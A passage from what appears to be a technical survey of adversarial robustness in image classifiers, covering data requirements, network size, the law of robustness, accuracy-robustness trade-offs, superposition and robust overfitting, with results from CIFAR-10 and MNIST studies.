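The statistical account explains well why a robust generalisation gap exists and why it is small on MNIST, but it is much worse at explaining why the gap closes so slowly. In the Gaussian example with d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, the robust error falls from about 48% with one training example to less than 1% with five. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is still 74% after training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Photographs are harder to classify than two Gaussian clouds, but the theorem behind the account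 gives no reason to expect such slow improvement.

The cause of the failures also changes when a network sees each generated image only once. The training loss then measures performance on unseen generated images, so training and test accuracy on them are almost the same. If the network still makes many errors, it isn't because it has memorised a small training set. Some errors on real photographs may come from their differences from generated ones, but a network that fails on generated images has not learned to classify them robustly.

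More data could also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model with all coordinates of θ equal to 1 or −1, the same weights are best for clean and robust accuracy, so a learner with enough examples loses no clean accuracy by training for robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) presents a problem in which ordinary and robust training reach the same optimal solution with unlimited data. The leading CIFAR-10 network, which loses little clean accuracy, fits this pattern. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more training data can instead widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

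A shortage of data makes overfitting possible, but none of these theorems describes how a network changes during training, so they can't explain why robust test accuracy peaks early and then falls. They also don't explain why protection is weak outside the threat set on CIFAR-10, where thresholding doesn't help networks.

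## The size of network that robust learning needs

A network that is still not robust after training on hundreds of millions of images may be too small. A network of a given size can produce only certain decision boundaries, and if none of them is robust, neither more data nor better training will help. A robust boundary has to pass between the ε-tubes of different classes, which are closer together than the classes themselves, so it may need a more complicated shape. Networks used in practice might therefore be large enough to separate natural images but too small to separate the tubes around them.

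### A boundary between two circles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two concentric circles of radii r₁ and r₂, one for each class. They consider ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so in two dimensions its decision boundary consists of straight segments. A robust boundary must stay outside the inner tube, which reaches out to r₁ + ε, and inside the outer tube, which starts at r₂ − ε. The longest segment that fits touches the inner tube at its midpoint and the outer tube at both ends. To go all the way round, the boundary needs at least

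π / arccos( (r₁ + ε) / (r₂ − ε) )

segments. For radii 1 and 3, the number grows as follows.

| ε | Gap between the tubes | Fewest segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 71 |

Making the gap a hundred times narrower takes only about ten times as many segments. The network that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained on their Circles dataset had 100 hidden units, enough to form a regular polygon with 100 sides. That polygon would be robust even at ε = 0.999, and at any codimension, because the network could give the empty dimensions zero weight. The trained network nevertheless became less robust as the codimension increased, so its size can't have been the reason.

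Flat pieces fit between spheres much less easily in high dimensions. Let r be the reach, which is half the gap between the two spheres, and let τ = r − ε be the room left between each tube and the decision axis. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robust ReLU network must divide the space into at least

2√π · [Γ((d + 1)/2) / Γ(d/2)] · [(r₁ + r) / 4τ]^((d−1)/2)

linear regions. For radii 1 and 3 and ε = 0.9, this is about 10³⁶ regions at d = 100 and about 10¹⁰⁷⁵ at d = 3,072. For the same spheres, the bound stops being exponential once ε is half the reach or less.

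A network can have that many regions without having many parameters. To separate the spheres, it can approximate the square of each coordinate with a piecewise-linear curve and add up the results. At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.9, about 130 pieces per coordinate are enough. This takes about 400,000 hidden units, each connected to a single coordinate. Every combination of pieces is a separate region, so this network has about 130³⁰⁷² of them. The number of hidden units grows only as d^1.5. So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a robust network for the spheres must be impractically large.

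### Robust on the training set, robust on new inputs

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a ReLU network with about nd weights can correctly classify every permitted perturbation of n d-dimensional training examples, as long as the perturbations are shorter than a quarter of the distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, and researchers have trained larger networks.

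Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, refined this result. In their analysis, the number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on ρ, the perturbation radius divided by half the distance between the closest two training examples with different labels. If ρ is below 1/(5n√d), robust fitting needs about as few parameters as ordinary fitting. For CIFAR-10 that threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, far too small to matter in practice.

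At larger values of ρ, the first hidden layer may need at least ρ²d units. Suppose one class contains only the origin and the other contains the d unit vectors along the axes. A first layer with m units responds to at most m independent directions. For at least one of the unit vectors, the part that affects the layer has length √(m/d) or less. If that length is below ρ, an attacker can remove this part, and the network then gives the vector the same output as the origin. Convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 normally meet this requirement, because their first layer has more outputs than the image has colour values.

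Being robust on new inputs can take far more parameters. Li and colleagues prove that the number needed is sometimes exponential in d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. They place the data on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates and assign each grid point an arbitrary class. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below it for the other. An ordinary classifier needs only the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to exactly ½, so a robust network must encode the class of each grid point based on its position. With ten grid values per axis and d = 3,072, their bound is about 10⁵¹² parameters, apart from an unspecified constant.

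Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from the training algorithms. However, even a network with unlimited expressive power would fail on their example if it were trained on a realistic amount of data. The labels are arbitrary, so the training set provides no information about the class of a grid point it doesn't contain. The example therefore can't show whether the failure comes from too few parameters or too little data. In photographs, unlike in the example, the class follows patterns that carry over from one image to another.

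### Why intrinsic dimension matters more

Li and colleagues prove that a network of size exp(O(k)), up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is enough for robust classification of data on a k-dimensional manifold. But this result covers only perturbations that stay on the manifold, so it leaves out the off-manifold directions that, according to the geometric explanation, cause the difficulty.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers show what those directions add. An input x is closer to a training example a than to another example b if

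2a·x − ‖a‖² > 2b·x − ‖b‖².

Both sides are linear in x, so a ReLU network can compute this score for every training example, find the highest score in each class and compare them. This reproduces the nearest-neighbour classifier exactly and takes about nd weights. By the covering theorem of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, this classifier is correct on the whole ε-tube if it has enough training examples, and the number required is exponential in k and doesn't depend on d. A network whose size is at most exponential in k and proportional to d is therefore enough for robustness to off-manifold attacks.

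The tube has d dimensions, but a network doesn't need exponentially many parameters in d to classify it, which is evidence against using the tube's dimension as the measure of difficulty. The construction is still impractical for photographs, because covering their manifold would take far more than 50,000 images.

Li and colleagues also prove that a size exponential in k can be necessary. If the classes are at least 2s apart in the maximum norm, their lower bound is proportional to

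(2s√(d/k))^(−k/2).

Robustness at ε = 8/255 is possible only if the classes are more than 16/255 apart. With d = 3,072 and k = 20, the expression is then at most about 12. Unless the unspecified constant is extremely large, the bound doesn't rule out any network that people would use on CIFAR-10.

### The law of robustness

Another argument for large networks concerns how smooth a function can be if it fits noisy data. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of distance that its input moves, so a small constant limits the effect of every small perturbation. Suppose that the labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and that a function with p parameters fits n training labels more closely than the noise should allow. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that its Lipschitz constant must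 then be at least about

√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the error falls below the noise level. Fitting the labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n and d takes about nd.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. Suppose each label is randomly −1 or +1. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L can't be close to −1 on a substantial share of inputs and close to +1 on another. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function is close to it on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), so a fixed function fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like eᵖ functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

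The law is nearly the best possible for well-spread data, because a function that places a smooth bump at each training example fits any labels with a small Lipschitz constant and has n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law holds with k in place of d on some curved manifolds. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues' estimates of k would put nk between about 650,000 and 1.3 million, while nd is about 150 million. Wang and colleagues' network has 267 million parameters, more than either figure, so the law gives no reason to think that such networks are too small for the original training set.

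With 300 million synthetic images, nk would be several billion. But the law applies only to a network that fits the noise in its labels, and a network that sees each image once or twice has little chance to do so. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust networks may need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right effective dimension or noise level for real images.

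Later work has generalized the law. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the weights aren't extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) develops a counterpart for classifiers that uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to several other kinds of data, including inputs that depend on one another.

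None of these results guarantees that a large network will be robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which keep their hidden weights random and train only the output layer. These models are non-robust at any size, by the measure of sensitivity used in that work.

### From smooth fitting to robust generalisation

The law concerns training error, whereas adversarial training fails mainly on new images. Bubeck and Sellke described the connection between the two as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up. They use squared error as the loss. If the noise has variance σ², no function can have an average test loss below σ². A function with Lipschitz constant L and clean training loss T has a training loss under attack of at most (√T + Lε)². The difference between its test and training losses under attack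 is therefore at least

σ² − (√T + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.1, T = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, for example, the gap is at least 0.06. Smoothness keeps the training loss low under attack, but the test loss can't fall below the noise level σ². So a network with enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly will still have a robust generalisation gap. The result doesn't cover data without label noise, where σ² is zero.

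More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For arbitrary data, their bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For CIFAR-10, this factor is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, so the bound hardly grows. For functions that also have a low loss under attack, the bound depends on ε as well.

Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that network size affects the bounds only under further assumptions about the data, such as those of Bubeck and Sellke. The paper by More and colleagues thus connects smoothness with robust generalisation, but it doesn't show that a larger network generalises better. It contains no experiments.

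### Experiments with larger and smaller networks

Early experiments found that network size matters for robustness. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks of increasing size. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The smallest networks had learned essentially nothing, since a network can score about 10% by giving the same answer for every digit. Bubeck and Sellke read these results from Mądry and colleagues' graph.

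Bubeck and Sellke compare these figures with their law, which would require 1 million to 10 million parameters for an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The agreement is loose, and the experiment measured robust test accuracy in the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

The jump could also occur if smaller networks can represent a robust classifier but adversarial training doesn't find it. Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholding the pixels makes digits much easier to classify robustly. A thresholding filter needs only a few parameters if every pixel shares it, so a small network could combine such a filter with an ordinary digit classifier.

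In several CIFAR-10 results, the network's size did not limit its robustness. Better synthetic images, along with other changes in training, raised robust accuracy by about seven points without a larger network, and Bartoldson and colleagues then did slightly better with a network less than a third as large. Rice and colleagues' network lost about eight points of robust accuracy to robust overfitting, so it could represent a better classifier than its final one.

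The clearest case is Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Planes dataset, where adversarial training failed to learn a flat boundary that even a network with no hidden units can represent.

Network size probably matters more once data is plentiful, as the results of Debenedetti and colleagues and the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. A network trained on hundreds of millions of images could still make errors because its capacity is limited, but it could equally be because training stopped short of the best weights.

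Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, could help distinguish these causes. Bubeck and Sellke prove that their law still essentially applies to a distilled network, because it can represent only what its own parameters allow. So if a small network became more robust by copying a large robust one on perturbed images than by training directly, its size couldn't have been what limited its robustness under direct training. A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, because the copying itself might have gone wrong.

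Limited size could explain part of the loss of clean accuracy, because a network that can't fit a boundary between the tubes may misclassify some natural images to withstand more attacks. It could also contribute to the slow gains from compute. But it doesn't explain why a network that already fits every perturbed training image loses robust test accuracy with further training.

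## Conflict between accuracy and robustness

Even a network with unlimited capacity and unlimited training data might have to give up some clean accuracy to become robust. Some patterns in natural images may predict the class well but be so faint that a permitted perturbation reverses them. Adversarial training has to discard these patterns, which ordinary training uses. On this account, the loss of clean accuracy comes from the data, so no improvement in training would remove all of it.

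### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple model. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Every other feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

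Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of one weak feature matches the class 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features and give the strong one little weight.

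An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. Their average then has a mean of −0.03, and its sign is correct only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature and gets 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

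Classifiers that combine the two kinds of feature also face this conflict. After the attack, the weak features of class +1 look exactly like those of clean inputs from class −1. Only the strong feature distinguishes the two groups, and it equals +1 in 95% of the attacked inputs and 5% of the clean ones. A classifier that answers +1 when the strong feature is +1 and the weak features look like class −1 is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the clean ones, which are 19 times rarer. A classifier with clean error δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

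The theorem requires ε to be at least 2η. At ε = 0.015, the weak features alone would still give 93% accuracy under attack. The conflict is severe only when perturbations are large compared with the signal in each weak feature. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate can carry the same signal, and a learner with enough examples can then train for robustness without losing accuracy.

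Linear classifiers for MNIST behave much as the model predicts. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

They also varied the number of training images for deep networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. If a shortage of data were the only cause of the drop in accuracy, more images should have made the drop smaller.

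### Two altered versions of CIFAR-10

The features in this model are given in advance. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for similar features in photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

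In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They recorded how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each image. Then they started from a randomly chosen image, or from noise, adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response, and gave it the original image's label. They trained a new network on these adjusted images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network's responses.

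| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust features, starting from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust features, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, standard network's features, starting from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

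With only the images changed, ordinary training produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. But this network was less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one, and at ε = 0.5 it had less than half the robust accuracy.

The second experiment used the mislabelled adversarial examples that the dimpled manifold model is also meant to explain. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every image in the new dataset looks mislabelled. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so that every cat was labelled a deer.

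A network trained on the randomly relabelled images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and one trained on the second version classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The second version is more convincing because a network that had learned the visible content of its training images would label every cat a deer and get almost no test images right. The correct answers must therefore have come from what the network learned from the perturbations.

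Some of the accuracy in the random version may come from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh's finding that the perturbations slightly alter these features too, and that these changes alone allow a small amount of test accuracy. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify. Non-robust features therefore account for some adversarial examples, but others exploit faults in a particular network.

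### Whether non-robust features are real features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that a useful feature should help more than one kind of learning. The paper used four methods to train networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden parts of it, or removing noise from it. The paper then tested how well a simple linear classifier could identify the classes from what each network had learned.

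Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one method, like a meaningless mark added to every training image of one class.

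The comparison with an added mark fails in one respect, because ordinary test images contain no such mark. A network that had learned only the mark would be guessing on them, whereas the network trained on mislabelled examples classified many of them correctly. A pattern can predict the label and still be of little use to a method that never sees labels. The objection therefore shows that non-robust features are more narrowly useful than robust ones, but not that a classifier can discard them without losing accuracy.

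Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test networks trained on robust features. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the best robust accuracy was 18.93%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with weaker attacks. At a maximum-norm radius of 4/255, a comparable network reached 12.37%. The original effect persists under a stronger attack, but it is much too small for training on robust features to replace adversarial training.

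### Clean errors and boundary errors

A robust error can occur in two ways. Either the network misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but a permitted perturbation changes the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call these natural error and boundary error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

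For the leading network on RobustBench, boundary errors make up about three-quarters of the robust error.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. If f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for input x, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δ)) ].

The first term of the TRADES loss penalizes wrong predictions on clean images. The second penalizes differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, whether or not those predictions are correct. Increasing 1/λ puts more weight on the second term. Standard adversarial training compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the true label, so it can't adjust accuracy and stability separately.

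Zhang and colleagues trained a network of moderate size on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with PGD at about 8/255.

| Weight on stability, 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off worsens as the weight grows. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by four, while raising it from 2 to 5 increases robust accuracy by about two and a half points and reduces clean accuracy by three and a half. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

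These results describe one network and one training method. The decomposition doesn't imply a conflict, since both kinds of error could be zero. To show that a conflict is possible, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into segments of length ε whose classes alternate. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%. In this example, though, the attacker can change the true class of any input.

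### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets contain no such strips. They measured the maximum-norm distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair of training images | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
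| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

All the distances exceed 2ε once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed. Yang and colleagues prove that if the full classes are more than 2ε apart, assigning each input to the closest class is both accurate and robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell made a similar argument for the decision axis. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets.

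The theorem assumes that the full classes are separated, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appears in the test sets. They also point out that the full classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap.

However, a dataset drawn from that model would pass their test, even though the conflict is provable in the model. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest two examples of different classes would be about 4.4 apart in the maximum norm, more than 30 times 2ε. This is because the maximum norm is the largest difference in any coordinate, and at least one of 10,000 noisy coordinates almost always differs by a large amount. So the distances between images in a dataset can't show whether accuracy and robustness conflict in the distribution that produced them.

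A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of classification problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. In each problem, the sign of one coordinate always gives the class, so a learner can easily find a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but this doesn't help the learner find the robust one.

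The training results of Yang and colleagues are better evidence against an unavoidable conflict. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of perturbed training images correctly, but only 83.51% of clean test images. Because the network was both accurate and robust on the training images, much of its clean test error came from poor generalisation. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. On SVHN this raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and accuracy under PGD from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both accuracies for TRADES but only clean accuracy for standard adversarial training. A conflict may still limit the best possible network, but these networks hadn't reached that limit.

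### Training for too large a perturbation

Robust training can also make a network ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study perturbations that change an image's true class but not the network's answer. They call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples, though these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

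To produce these examples automatically for MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for slight shifts and rotations. They then moved the test digit towards it, within the permitted radius. They also made some examples by hand. They counted a change of class only if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on the new digit.

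| Perturbation | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.3 | 21% changed class | 26% changed class |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.4 | 37% changed class | 88% changed class |

One network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of size ε = 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was correct, but for many of these images the original label was no longer right.

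These results also show that distances within a dataset can overstate how far an image can safely be perturbed. People saw a different digit in about a quarter of the hand-made images at a radius of 0.3, so an image of another class can lie within 0.3 of a real digit, even though the closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single radius can avoid both kinds of failure, because pixel distance doesn't match human perception. A change that turns a 3 into a 5 may be smaller than one that leaves it a 3. A network trained at a small radius can then be fooled by the harmless change, while one trained at a large radius learns to ignore the meaningful one. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the problem appears as the invalid perturbed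 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, about 7% of the test set.

### More features than dimensions

One recent explanation for why small perturbations can disrupt a network's features is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. In a layer with 20 units, at most 20 feature directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the layer represents 100 features, their directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), superposition is normal in modern networks. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions.

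Natural inputs activate few features at a time, so the interference is usually small, but an attacker can change many features at once so that their interference adds up. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly through 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. Changing the other 99 features by 0.01 each, with the right signs, can then move the reading of a target feature by about 0.2, which is 20 times the effect of changing the target itself by 0.01. This calculation ignores the thresholds that networks learn to suppress small interference.

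Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition and halved the average interference. In ResNet-18, where they couldn't measure superposition directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The approximations were more accurate for more robust networks, as expected if fewer features overlap. But adversarial training might simplify the activity in other ways, and nobody has yet changed superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes.

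*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of small network, adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training did, and that the dropped features were the non-robust ones, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. With fewer features to store, the network needed less overlap between them. On this account, reduced superposition is a consequence of discarding non-robust features rather than a separate cause of robustness.

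This pattern doesn't always hold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard relative to the network's size, but can increase the number of features when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), examines the evidence that superposition explains adversarial vulnerability and the assumptions needed to recover features from a trained network.

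Gorton and Lewis instead suggest that robust networks lose clean accuracy because they can't pack features as tightly in superposition, which reduces their capacity. If so, a wide enough network could keep all its features without overlap and lose no clean accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, width makes no difference, because the perturbation reverses the weak features before they reach the network.

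### Relation to the geometric explanation

Of the five shortcomings, the conflict account best explains the loss of clean accuracy. The covering argument can't explain this loss, though the conflict account doesn't predict its size. The conflict account explains less about the other four. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each training image, so robust generalisation needs more images. But the robust classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues has 95% robust accuracy on both training and test data. It also withstands any ε below 1, far above the 0.06 used in the example, so the model doesn't reproduce the weak protection that real networks have outside their threat set. A mixture of features of many strengths might reproduce it, because adversarial training would keep features that are only just strong enough to survive at the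 trained radius. The account doesn't explain robust overfitting, and a fixed conflict would cap robust accuracy instead of allowing slow gains from compute.

The account shares some of its mathematics with the geometric explanation. Xiao and colleagues use a formula for how adversarial training enlarges the variances of a Gaussian model that appeared earlier in work by Ilyas and colleagues. In both analyses, adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on directions in which the data varies little. Xiao and colleagues regard these directions as leaving the data manifold, while Ilyas and colleagues regard them as non-robust features. A direction can be both if the small variation along it differs systematically between classes.

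The two accounts disagree about whether such directions carry information. Haldar and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves a network sensitive to off-manifold directions mainly because nothing in that training removes the network's random initial weights. A second network could learn nothing about natural images from purely random weights. The results with mislabelled examples therefore favour non-robust features, unless the dimpled manifold model's geometric explanation of them is right. The model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't need off-manifold directions, because its weak features vary freely and the attack only shifts them within their natural range.

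The two explanations also predict different outcomes as training improves. If ε is smaller than the reach, the geometric explanation allows the loss of clean accuracy to shrink to zero, whereas under an inherent conflict some loss would remain. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 nearly matches an ordinary one on clean images, but it is larger and was trained on far more data, including synthetic images. Training an ordinary network of the same design on the same synthetic images would show how much robust training still reduces clean accuracy.

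## Overfitting and optimisation during adversarial training

A shortage of data, a small network or a conflict with clean accuracy would limit the best network that adversarial training can produce. None of these explains robust overfitting, in which training produces a good network and then makes it worse. Several researchers therefore look for the cause in the training process, either in what the network memorises or in how the optimiser changes its weights.

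### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the error on perturbed test images (robust test error) throughout training. They cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut and about eight percentage points higher by the end. They found the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they continued to train a publicly released ImageNet network at ε = 4/255, its robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the rise, and never achieved as low an error as a sudden cut.

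Stopping at the best epoch improved robustness about as much as most later changes to the algorithm. The original report on TRADES gave a robust test error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training. That figure came from an early epoch, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the error reached 50.6%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% with the same network design and attack.

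Choosing the epoch by its test error gives an unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and stopped at the epoch with the lowest error on those images. They used a smaller network for this experiment and for their comparison with other remedies.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
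| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Hiding a square patch of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly lowered the best error. With them, the error fluctuated a lot between epochs, and Rice and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two columns to this fluctuation. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but at every width the final network was clearly worse than the best one.

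### Memorising labels that no longer fit

An ordinary training label puts 100% of the probability on one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and a good classifier should be less sure of them after the worst permitted perturbation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes that the network eventually memorises the overconfident labels of these hard images and becomes less robust on new images.

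Two observations support this. First, robust overfitting didn't occur at small ε, where the original labels should still fit, but most explanations of robust overfitting predict that it fades as ε shrinks. Second, two networks that differed only in their random seeds had high adversarial losses on much the same training images, so the difficulty comes from the data and not from one training run. This doesn't show that memorising those images causes robust overfitting.

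*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the mismatch as label noise. If 95% of people would call a photograph a cat, but only 70% would after the attack, adversarial training still uses the original label. Correcting the labels with a model's predicted probabilities reduced robust overfitting. This is better evidence that the mismatch causes overfitting, because the experiment changed the labels directly. But less confident labels also regularise the network, so they could help even if the original labels were right. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are an extreme form of this mismatch.

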